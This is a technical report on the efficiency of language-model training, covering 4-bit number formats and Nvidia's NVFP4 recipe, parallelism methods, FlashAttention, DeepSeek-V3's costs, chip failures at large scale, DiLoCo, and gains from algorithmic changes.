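A better format may also need less support from other techniques. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a Huawei format that spreads its scales over three levels within blocks of 64 values and also uses 4.5 bits per value. With no stabilizing techniques, its final loss was 1.55% above that of full-precision training, compared with 1.79% for fully stabilized MXFP4 and 2.00% for NVFP4 with only its matrix-wide scale. NVFP4 did not train at all without that scale, but Nvidia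 regards the scale as part of the format, so testing NVFP4 without it is less natural than it looks. Huawei's chips cannot yet run any of these formats directly, so the experiments simulated them in BF16, which reproduces the rounding but gives no information about speed.

### The four parts of Nvidia's recipe

Training a typical layer takes three large matrix multiplications. The forward pass multiplies the layer's inputs (its activations) by its weights, which make up most of the model's parameters. The backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the weights to get the gradient for the previous layer, and by the activations to calculate how each weight should change. Nvidia's recipe uses NVFP4 for all three. Attention scores, normalization, the master weights and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back stay in 16 or 32 bits.

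When Nvidia simply rounded every such layer of its test models to NVFP4, training diverged, meaning the loss shot up instead of falling. The last layers were the most sensitive, and the gradients for their weights had the largest rounding errors. The first part of the recipe is therefore **keeping some layers in BF16**. Nvidia recommends about 15% of the network, mostly at the end. Keeping only the first layers of a 1.2-billion-parameter model in BF16 did not help.

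**Random Hadamard transforms** spread each outlier over its neighbours. A Hadamard matrix contains only +1 and −1, apart from a constant factor, and multiplying by it rotates a short run of numbers. It turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which FP4 can hold without erasing anything. Rotating both inputs of a multiplication leaves the answer unchanged. For example, the product of (8, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 4) is 8. The rotated versions are (4, 4, 4, 4) and (5, −1, −2, 0), whose product is also 4 × (5 − 1 − 2) = 8. The same rotation would turn (4, 4, 4, 4) into an outlier, so the recipe first flips some signs at random, which makes such cases rare. Leaving out the random signs made no difference on the 1.2-billion-parameter model but raised the loss on a 12-billion-parameter one.

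**Two-dimensional scaling** makes each weight round to the same value in the forward and backward passes. The forward pass reads the weight matrix along its rows and the backward pass along its columns, so one-dimensional blocks of 16 would group a weight with different neighbours in each pass. In the example above, 0.07 became 0.10 in a block with the outlier and 0.075 in a block without it. Using 0.10 in the forward pass and 0.075 in the backward pass would give the gradient of a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. Nvidia avoids this by giving each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale. For the same reason, the recipe leaves the weights unrotated and applies the Hadamard transform only in the multiplication that doesn't involve them.

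The last technique is **stochastic rounding** of the gradients. Rounding to the nearest value always turns 0.1 into 0, so if a weight's gradient is 0.1 at every step, the weight never moves. Stochastic rounding turns 0.1 into 0.5 one time in five and into 0 otherwise, so the average is right and the errors tend to cancel over many steps, but each rounding is less accurate. When Nvidia applied the method to weights or activations instead, training of the 1.2-billion-parameter model diverged.

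To check that each part matters, Nvidia took the 12-billion-parameter model after 3.4 trillion tokens and continued its training with one part removed at a time. Removing stochastic rounding, the transforms or two-dimensional scaling made the loss worse. Training stayed stable with only the last four blocks of the network kept in BF16 instead of ten.

### The 12-billion-parameter run

The main test in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compared two complete training runs of the same model on 10 trillion tokens, one in NVFP4 and one in FP8. The model mixes Transformer layers with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. The NVFP4 loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 loss while the learning rate (the size of each optimizer step) was constant. The learning rate then fell over the last fifth of the run, and the NVFP4 loss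 ended slightly more than 1.5% above the FP8 loss.

Most benchmark scores were close. On MMLU-Pro, NVFP4 scored 62.58 and FP8 scored 62.62. NVFP4 was 3 points ahead on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2 points behind on the harder MATH set. It did worse on coding, averaging 56.67 against 59.52 for FP8. Nvidia suspects noise, because the score on one of the two coding tests dropped at the last checkpoint. That is plausible, since the mathematics scores differed by similar amounts in opposite directions, but NVFP4 was behind on both coding tests and Nvidia ran each format only once. The baseline was FP8, so the comparison does not measure how far NVFP4 falls short of BF16.

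Nvidia could close the loss gap by switching to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens, shortly after the learning rate started to fall. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5% and required doing about 6% of the run's computation in BF16.

### Released models

Nvidia has since trained two of its released Nemotron 3 models in NVFP4, though it still used BF16 for the smallest, Nemotron 3 Nano. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture of experts with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger one with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, Ultra took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is the largest run known to have used FP4, and the largest runs today probably use at least thirty times as much computation.

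Nvidia had no BF16 version of Ultra for comparison, so it took checkpoints after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The NVFP4 loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. This test may understate the gap, since a model trained in BF16 from the start might have pulled further ahead. The smallest of the three final gaps, 0.03%, is the least reassuring because training was going wrong in both formats during that comparison.

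Ultra's training diverged twice. The first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, came from a rounding error outside the 4-bit layers. To speed up communication between chips, Nvidia had started adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Part of that gradient came from an extra objective, predicting a few tokens ahead, whose two predictions each had a weight of only 0.05. BF16 has seven mantissa bits, so adding a number smaller than about 1/256 of the running total changes nothing, and the extra objective's contribution was lost. Nvidia fixed the problem by going back to an earlier checkpoint and to FP32. It never found the cause of the second divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not help, but lowering the learning rate early did, and Nvidia shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens as a result.

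Super's training was stable, but by the end 7% of the weight gradients were exactly zero, which was a warning sign. In a test on Nano, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after a trillion tokens, and the number fell back to normal when Nvidia switched the model to BF16. Zero gradients also build up in BF16 runs, but much later.

*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports training a smaller model in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens, followed by a BF16 phase. The NVFP4 phase included the first and last layers, which Nvidia's recipe exempts.

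### The 2026 comparison of recipes

Other groups have proposed ways to stabilize FP4, usually after short tests on small models. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best of these methods into one recipe and compared it with Nvidia's 2025 recipe. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) and an ordinary model with 8 billion, each for up to a trillion tokens.

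The new recipe changes three of the four parts. It replaces two-dimensional scaling with ordinary blocks of 16, and for the backward pass it rounds the already rounded weights again along the columns. It applies larger Hadamard transforms to both backward multiplications and draws new random signs throughout training. For the gradients it uses MS-EDEN, which combines a random rotation with a correction to each block's scale. This keeps the rounded values correct on average, with less error than stochastic rounding. The recipe also chooses between two scales for each block of weights or activations, mapping the largest value to either 6 or 4. In a block with a maximum of 1.2, the first scale turns 1.0 into 5, which is halfway between the available values 4 and 6 and comes back as 0.8 or 1.2. The second turns it into 3.3, which rounds to 3 and comes back as 0.9.

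| Model, 1 trillion tokens | Gap to BF16 loss, new recipe | Improvement on the 2025 recipe | Largest difference between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | under 0.81% | 0.36 points | 0.06% |
| 8 billion | under 1.2% | 0.24 points | 0.03% |

The improvements in loss are much larger than the noise. They don't show up in benchmark scores, where most differences between the two recipes were smaller than the differences between repeated runs of the same recipe.

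The comparison supported keeping the fourth part, the BF16 layers. When Agrusa and colleagues rounded every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training diverged after about 300 billion tokens, even with the new recipe. It is unclear why Dory did not diverge in a run fifteen times as long. Dory is smaller, and its design holds the weights to a fixed length, which may limit the errors.

The comparison also casts doubt on much of the earlier evidence, because the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens and the weaker ones often looked better at first. Short tests can reveal a recipe that fails outright, but they are poor at predicting which one will have the lowest loss after trillions of tokens.

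### Chip speed and run speed

For matrix multiplication, a Blackwell chip is twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16. In FP4 it is four times as fast on the GB200 version and six times as fast on the GB300. A training step also includes work that stays in higher precision, as well as time spent moving data. If the multiplications that switch format take up a share f of the original step time and become s times faster, the whole step speeds up by

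1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of step time that switches | FP8 (2×) | FP4 (4×) | FP4 (6×) | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.60× | 1.71× | 2× |
| 70% | 1.54× | 2.11× | 2.40× | 3.33× |
| 90% | 1.82× | 3.08× | 4.00× | 10× |

Keeping 15% of the layers in BF16 reduces the share of the training step that lower precision speeds up. If multiplications take 70% of the step time and 15% of that time stays in BF16, a chip that runs the remaining multiplications 4× faster speeds up the whole step by 1.8×, and one that runs them 6× faster speeds it up by less than 2×.

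Measured gains are smaller still. Wang and colleagues timed forward and backward passes in both formats. On a 7-billion-parameter model with passages of 8,000 tokens, FP8 cut the total from 7.08 to 5.53 seconds. They call this 22% faster, but 22% less time means 1.28 times the speed. The backward pass became much quicker, while the forward pass slowed from 1.76 to 2.30 seconds. With passages of 32,000 tokens, FP8 saved 7% of the time on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 13% on the 7-billion-parameter model. Peak memory fell by only 5 to 14%, not by half as the shorter format might lead one to expect, partly because the master weights and the optimizer's records stay in FP32. These timings cover single steps and leave out most of the delays of a run on thousands of chips.

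*Dory1.0-4B* reports that the whole run was about 20% faster in FP4 than in BF16. The formula gives that speedup if only about a fifth of the original step time switched to multiplications that run four to six times faster. The share was probably larger, and the stabilizing techniques offset some of the gain. Taghian and colleagues argue that such techniques reduce the savings because they run in higher precision. For a square layer 4,096 wide, the Hadamard transforms add only about 0.2% to the operations in the multiplication they protect, but they have to read the matrices from memory, as does the search for the largest value that sets NVFP4's matrix-wide scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* says this memory traffic limits the transforms' speed, but its experiments do not include run times.

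### What a loss gap costs

A small loss gap can cancel much of the gain in speed, because the loss falls so slowly with compute. Suppose the loss follows

L = E + k / Cᵃ

where C is training compute and E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training removes because text is partly unpredictable. If rounding raises the loss by a fraction δ, the extra compute needed to get back to L is a factor of

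(1 + δ × L / (L − E))^(1/a)

The table gives the extra compute for a gap of 1% at a loss of 2.0. The values of E and a are assumptions chosen to show the range.

| Irreducible loss E | Extra compute if a = 0.1 | Extra compute if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.6 | 63% | 28% |

A 1% gap cancels more of the remaining progress when the model is closer to the irreducible loss, E. In practice, a fit that assumes a higher E needs a larger a to match the same data, which narrows the range.

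In Nvidia's comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4, making up one percentage point of loss took 36% more tokens, which matches a = 0.1 with E at about 1.4. That is several times more compute than most single improvements to model design save. The figure comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, and it may be somewhat high because enlarging the model while adding tokens would lower the loss with less compute.

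At that rate, making up the 2026 recipe's 0.81% loss gap takes about 28% more compute, and making up a gap of 0.35%, like Ultra's, takes about 11% more. A run that FP4 speeds up by only 20%, like Dory's, would lose overall with the larger gap and gain a little with the smaller one. On a well-tuned cluster where FP4 makes training 1.8 times as fast, it would be worthwhile with either gap. The gain is smaller for a developer who already trains in FP8, which has almost no loss gap.

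Nvidia's experience seems to contradict this conversion. When it switched Super to MXFP8, an 8-bit block format, shortly before the learning rate started to fall, the loss improved but no benchmark score showed a lasting gain, and Nvidia kept NVFP4 to the end. But the benchmarks may be too noisy to show the difference. By the coefficient Mertens and colleagues fitted for MMLU-Pro, 36% more compute would raise a score of 50% by 2 or 3 points. When Agrusa and colleagues trained the same model three times with the same recipe, its MMLU-Pro scores varied by about 3 points.

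## How do thousands of chips train one model without waiting for one another?

A chip reaches its peak speed only while it has numbers to multiply. In a large training run, it spends much of its time waiting for its own memory to deliver data or for another chip to finish, which is the main reason utilization is usually only 30 to 50%. Systems engineers try to shorten the waiting while leaving the calculation almost unchanged.

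### Why a model has to be split

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated that training in 16-bit precision with Adam, a standard optimizer, takes 16 bytes per parameter. The parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each. The optimizer uses the other 12 for a 32-bit master copy of the parameter and running averages of the gradient and its square. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters fill only 3 GB, but training them takes 24 GB, not counting activations. Activations took about 60 GB more for a batch of 32 passages. Recomputing most of them during the backward pass, instead of storing them, cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but requires 33% more computation. The total then just about fills a 32 GB chip of 2019.

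By the same count, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 would take 10.7 terabytes of memory. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so at least 134 chips would be needed to hold it. Even a single chip with enough memory would have needed about 300 years to finish the training run.

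Chips training the same model have to exchange gradients so that every copy of a parameter gets the same update. They also send activations when one chip's output is another's input, and parameters when one chip needs those stored on another. A server usually holds eight chips joined by fast links (Nvidia calls its links NVLink), and a slower network joins the servers.

### Dividing the work

In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and reads different passages. At the end of each step, the chips average their gradients and all make the same update, so chips that finish early wait for the slowest one. Because the method saves no memory, in 2019 it failed for models above about 1.4 billion parameters.

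Rajbhandari and colleagues' method, ZeRO, keeps data parallelism but removes the duplicated data. If 64 chips all store the same optimizer records, 63 copies are redundant. In ZeRO-1, each chip stores 1/64 of the records, updates the matching 1/64 of the parameters, and sends the results to the others. ZeRO-2 splits the gradients in the same way. ZeRO-3 also splits the parameters, so a chip must collect each layer's parameters from the others before using them, then discard them. For a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, the memory each chip needs falls from 120 GB to 31 GB with ZeRO-1, 17 GB with ZeRO-2 and 1.9 GB with ZeRO-3. The first two stages send no more data than plain data parallelism. ZeRO-3 sends 50% more, which makes it inefficient on slow networks (*Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning*, 2025).

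Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across chips. Two chips might each multiply half of a layer's weights by the same activations, but they must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Because chips may have to wait for one another at every layer, the method needs fast links between them. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers this way, the chips ran at less than 5% of their peak speed.

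Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes activations from one stage to the next. The last stage sits idle until the first activations reach it, and the first stage finishes before the last. Engineers therefore cut the batch into chunks, so that different stages can work on different chunks at the same time. With P stages and m chunks, a pass takes m + P − 1 time slots, and each chip works in m of them. With four stages, each chip is busy 25% of the time if there is one chunk and 80% if there are twelve.

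| Method | Each chip stores | Chips send | Chips wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | the whole model and all optimizer records | gradients, once per step | for the slowest chip, every step |
| ZeRO-1 | the whole model and a share of the optimizer records | gradients and updated parameters, once per step | for the slowest chip, every step |
| ZeRO-3 | a share of everything | parameters for every layer, and gradients | whenever parameters arrive late |
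| Tensor parallelism | a slice of each matrix | activations, at every layer | at every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | some consecutive layers | activations, between stages | while the pipeline fills and empties |

Large runs combine these methods. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues used tensor, pipeline and data parallelism together to run training steps of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips at 52% of their peak computing speed.

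The layout of the cluster determines where each method is used. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings, where a message takes 30 times as long to arrive between buildings as within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model, which is spread over thousands of chips, inside one building and sends only the gradients of data parallelism between buildings.

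### Gradient exchange against computation

Chips commonly average their gradients in a ring. Each chip splits its gradients into as many portions as there are chips, then passes one portion to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that portion and passes the sum on. After one circuit, each chip holds the finished total for one portion, and a second circuit passes those totals to every chip. Each chip sends nearly twice as much data as its gradients contain, however many chips take part.

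Suppose each chip holds a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model. The gradients take up 14 GB in BF16, and each chip sends twice that, 28 GB, to average them with the other chips' gradients. That takes 0.56 seconds over a network link of 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second, like those in DeepSeek's cluster. If each chip processes 16,000 tokens per step, the computation is 6 × 7 billion × 16,000, or 6.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes in 1.68 seconds. If the exchange starts only after the computation ends, the chips spend 25% of every step waiting for it.

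The size of the model cancels out of the comparison:

exchange time / computing time = (4N / B) / (6NT / F) = 2F / (3BT)

Here N is the number of parameters, B the speed of the network in bytes per second, T the number of tokens each copy of the model reads per step, and F the average speed that each of the copy's chips sustains. With the figures above, the two times are equal when T is about 5,300. If the chips compute four times as fast on the same network, T must be four times as large for the times to be equal. Communication takes longer relative to computation in a mixture of experts, because the model computes with only its active parameters but exchanges gradients for all of them. For DeepSeek-V3, this multiplies the ratio of communication time to computing time by 671/37, or about 18.

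Developers can raise T by using larger batches, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns less from each token. They can also overlap computation with communication. The backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, so the chips can send those while they compute the rest. In the example, the backward pass takes about 1.1 seconds, which is long enough for the whole exchange to run alongside it.

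### Waiting for memory

Even a chip working alone spends time waiting for data from memory. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, reads its main memory at 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. The memory next to its arithmetic units runs at about 19 terabytes a second, but holds only 192 KB for each of the chip's 108 processors.

Attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the earlier ones, used to make little use of this fast memory. The standard program calculated a score for every pair of tokens and wrote the whole table to main memory. It then read the table back to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, wrote those out, and read them again to take a weighted average of the tokens' values. For a passage of 1,024 tokens, the table has about a million entries, and the table grows with the square of the passage's length.

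*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided storing the table by keeping running totals. Suppose four tokens have unscaled weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and values 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the weighted average is 300/10, or 30. A chip can process the first two tokens, keep only their total weight (3) and weighted sum (50), then add 7 and 250 from the other two and divide at the end. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory and discards each block after use. The backward pass needs the scores again, so the chip recalculates them.

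| Attention in a mid-sized GPT-2, one A100 | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but takes less than a fifth of the time. Standard attention moves 40.3 GB, which takes 27 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes a second, so memory traffic accounted for most of its time. FlashAttention's output is the same apart from rounding, and the usual 6ND estimate of training compute does not change, so the gain comes entirely from better utilization. Whole training runs speed up less because attention is only part of the work. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 three times as fast as two widely used programs, but beat the speed record for BERT-large, an older Google model, by only 15%.

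Recent improvements have been smaller. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, rewrote FlashAttention-4 for Nvidia's current chips and made it 7.3% faster on average over 24 settings. In the form of attention that language models use, where a token can draw only on earlier ones, the backward pass became 8% faster but the forward pass became 1.5% slower. The remaining delays, which come from turning scores into weights and moving numbers around inside the chip, leave much less time to save.

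### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 37 billion active parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, or 54 days. Dividing the compute by 9.6 billion chip-seconds gives an average of 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip.

The H800's peak is about 10¹⁵ operations a second in BF16, which puts utilization at about 35%. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8, where the peak is twice as high, which puts utilization at 17%. The 35% figure is the one comparable with other developers' BF16 figures. Both utilization figures are slightly too low because 6ND omits some of the work in attention and in an extra objective that trained the model to predict more than one token ahead.

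*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours for this model. These predictions are close to the actual figures partly by luck. The paper estimated the amount of training text at 20 tokens per parameter, which gives nearly the right number of tokens when applied to all 671 billion parameters.

DeepSeek's main difficulty was communication between chips. It used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. DeepSeek spread the model's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. In most layers, every token had to travel to the chips holding its eight chosen experts, and the results had to travel back. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing.

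DeepSeek first limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crossed the slow network once for each server, at 50 GB a second, and the server's NVLink connections then passed it to the right chips at 160 GB a second. Sending activations in FP8 halved the traffic compared with BF16. DeepSeek also reserved 20 processors on each chip to manage the traffic. An H100 has 132 processors, so if the H800 has the same number, about 15% of each chip's processors did no training arithmetic.

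It then changed the pipeline, which had 16 stages. Its schedule, called DualPipe, feeds chunks in from both ends at once, so that the first and last stages both have work early on. Each chip pairs the forward pass of one chunk with the backward pass of another, and while one is sending data the other computes. The idle time per step falls from

(P − 1)(F + B) to (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W)

where F and B are the times for one chunk's forward and backward passes, F&B is the time for an overlapped pair, and W is the part of the backward pass that computes the weight gradients. If F is 1, B is 2, W is 1 and the pair takes 3, the idle time falls from 45 units to 14. With 64 chunks, or 192 units of useful work, the chips would be busy 93% of the time instead of 81%. An earlier schedule already gets the idle time down to 15 in this example, so DualPipe's main advantage is hiding the communication,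 which the example ignores. If communication really took as long as computing, hiding all of it would have made the run up to twice as fast.

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, pre-training cost $5.3 million. Extending the model to longer passages and post-training it brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours and $5.576 million. DeepSeek states that this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. For example, to check that FP8 was accurate enough, it trained models of two sizes on about a trillion tokens each. The total also leaves out salaries and the compute for the R1-series reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in post-training. Renting the same cluster for a full year would cost $36 million at the same price. The $5.6 million is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the run once the recipe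 is known, but it leaves out much of the cost of developing the model.

### When chips fail

DeepSeek's run was unusually smooth, and the company never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, or saved copy of the model. In ordinary training every chip takes part in every step, so when one fails they all stop, and the run resumes from the last checkpoint. Engineers call the share of time left for useful steps the effective training time. A run that reaches 40% of peak speed while working, but works only 90% of the time, averages 36% of peak.

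Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that even if each network link lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips should see its first link failure within half an hour. Meta still achieved an effective training time of 95 to 97% on a recurring job that used about 32,000 chips, according to Salpekar and colleagues. They report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day for a cluster of that size. Faulty memory on the chips was the largest single cause of interruptions.

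At about 100,000 chips, they report a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting took up to 10 minutes, partly because all the chips had to reconnect. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 useful minutes out of every 18.

Meta divided the chips into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. The repaired group copies the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for one step. It then receives the same update as the other groups, so its copy matches theirs. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3.

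| Run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 3 hours | over 90% |
| ByteDance's ByteRobust system, three months | 9,600 | not given | 97% |
| Meta's recurring job | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, all chips restart | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, one group restarts | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

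The Llama 3 and ByteRobust figures come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Meta did much worse with its older model OPT-175B (2022), spending 56% of the training time dealing with failures, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026).

The 44% depends heavily on the failure rate. If the 100,000-chip cluster had failed at the same rate per server as the smaller one, it would have stopped about every 50 minutes and spent 80% of its time training, even with a full restart after each failure. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes, which would leave 67% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain why their larger cluster failed so much more often per server.

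Some faults don't stop the run. Meta traced 37 interruptions to seven servers that had been producing wrong numbers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped above ten million. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that such an error happened every week or two during Gemini training. A part that still works but has slowed down is also hard to find, and every other chip has to wait for it at each step.

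### Exchanging less often

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces communication by letting copies of the model train separately between synchronizations. Each copy, called a learner, starts from the same parameters, takes perhaps 24 ordinary steps on its own share of the text, and then sends the change in each parameter. A second optimizer treats the average change as one large gradient and updates the shared parameters, and all the learners continue from there. If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two learners move it to 0.90 and 0.94, the average change is −0.08, so simple averaging would give 0.92. DiLoCo's second optimizer also has momentum, which adds part of the previous changes, and this improves the model considerably compared with simple averaging.

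Exchanging once every 24 steps cuts the data sent by a factor of 24, but the network still has to carry each exchange all at once. A later version divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one per step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also lets learners continue without waiting for one another. A central program on ordinary processors merges the work of whichever learners have reported, giving more weight to those that have processed more text. For a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, Google calculated how fast a network would have to be for the chips to spend 90% of their time computing.

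| Method | Two sites | Eight sites |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 104 Gbit/s | 183 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 1.7 Gbit/s | 3.0 Gbit/s |
| The same, sending 4-bit numbers | 0.43 Gbit/s | 0.75 Gbit/s |

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as in a single data centre, while data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a developer planning a large run across regions would reserve a faster network.

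With eight learners, DiLoCo had little effect on quality. For models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, the average score on text benchmarks changed by −0.7, +0.3 and +0.2 points compared with data parallelism. On image benchmarks, DiLoCo scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower at all three sizes. Google describes the two methods as equal, which is fair for text but slightly overstates DiLoCo's results on images.

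More learners make the penalty larger. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) trained a 512-million-parameter model with DiLoCo and got a loss of 2.81 with 8 learners, 2.87 with 16 and 2.93 with 32. Going from 8 to 16 learners raised the loss by about 2%. Making that up would take nearly twice the compute at the rate Nvidia found when comparing FP4 formats (36% more tokens for each percentage point of loss), although a model this small would probably need less. The paper's variant, SparseLoCo, sends only a fraction of each learner's update and degrades less as learners are added. A collaborative run with learners around the world used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model.

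Researchers disagree about how well DiLoCo works. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) found its version of the method worse than data parallelism even in pre-training. Douillard and colleagues attribute the difference in results to how carefully each team made the method work. Google's largest quality test trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10²² FLOP. That is about a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's compute and probably some ten-thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs.

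DiLoCo may turn out to be most useful for coping with chip failures. Google simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year. With 1.2 million chips, data parallelism used 58% of the available chip time for useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Eight independent learners used 88%. With 150,000 chips, closer to the size of today's clusters, data parallelism used 88% and the eight learners used 98%.

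### The ceiling on systems gains

Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so a developer at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5, and only once. The practical limit is lower because some operations will always wait for data. By contrast, software progress is estimated to cut the compute needed for a given result several-fold every year. Narayanan and colleagues reached 52% utilization in 2021, and ByteDance reached 55% in 2024 on four times as many chips. DeepSeek's 35% came from training a mixture of experts over slower links, which is a harder case. These figures show little sign of an upward trend.

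But utilization would have fallen sharply if engineers had kept using the old methods on larger clusters. In 2019, data parallelism alone could not train a model much larger than GPT-2, and splitting matrices across two servers left the chips below 5% of peak. Meta's calculation for 100,000 chips shows the same problem at a larger scale, with restarts taking more than half the time. Engineers did a great deal of work to hold utilization steady as clusters grew from dozens of chips to a hundred thousand, but that work barely shows up in the accounting identity because utilization changed little.

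How much credit systems engineering deserves depends on what would have happened without it. Spending and utilization together have raised training compute about 28,000-fold since GPT-2. If GPT-2's chips ran at 11% of peak and today's run at 40%, higher utilization accounts for a factor of 3.6, or 13% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose instead that without new systems methods, a larger budget could have raised training compute only tenfold, because the extra chips would have spent most of their time waiting. Under the Shapley division that Ho and colleagues used, engineering then accounts for about 45% of the gain. The tenfold limit is a guess, and a higher limit would lower that share. Spending has less effect without the engineering, and better engineering on GPT-2's budget would have saved its developers at most about $39,000.

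## How much did better algorithms save, and why does the answer depend on the size of the run?

Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms by fitting a formula to published results, which does not show which algorithms were responsible. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known design changes of the period. Together, the changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Published estimates for what they did not test (2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better text and 1.6× for better tokenizers) raise the total to about 76. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining factor of 290 to two changes that save more compute the larger the run is.

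### One change at a time

The test model had 3.6 million parameters, about 1/400 as many as GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues swapped one modern component for an older one, tried several learning rates, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which they chose because it was the lowest that every variant reached. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of 200, meaning the models were about as uncertain as if they were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

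| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

RMSNorm and LayerNorm are two ways to normalize, or rescale, the numbers that flow through the network. An activation is the simple function a layer applies between its multiplications. Each change gives a gain of less than 2×, and other researchers have measured different values, such as gains from 10% to 70% for rotary encoding.

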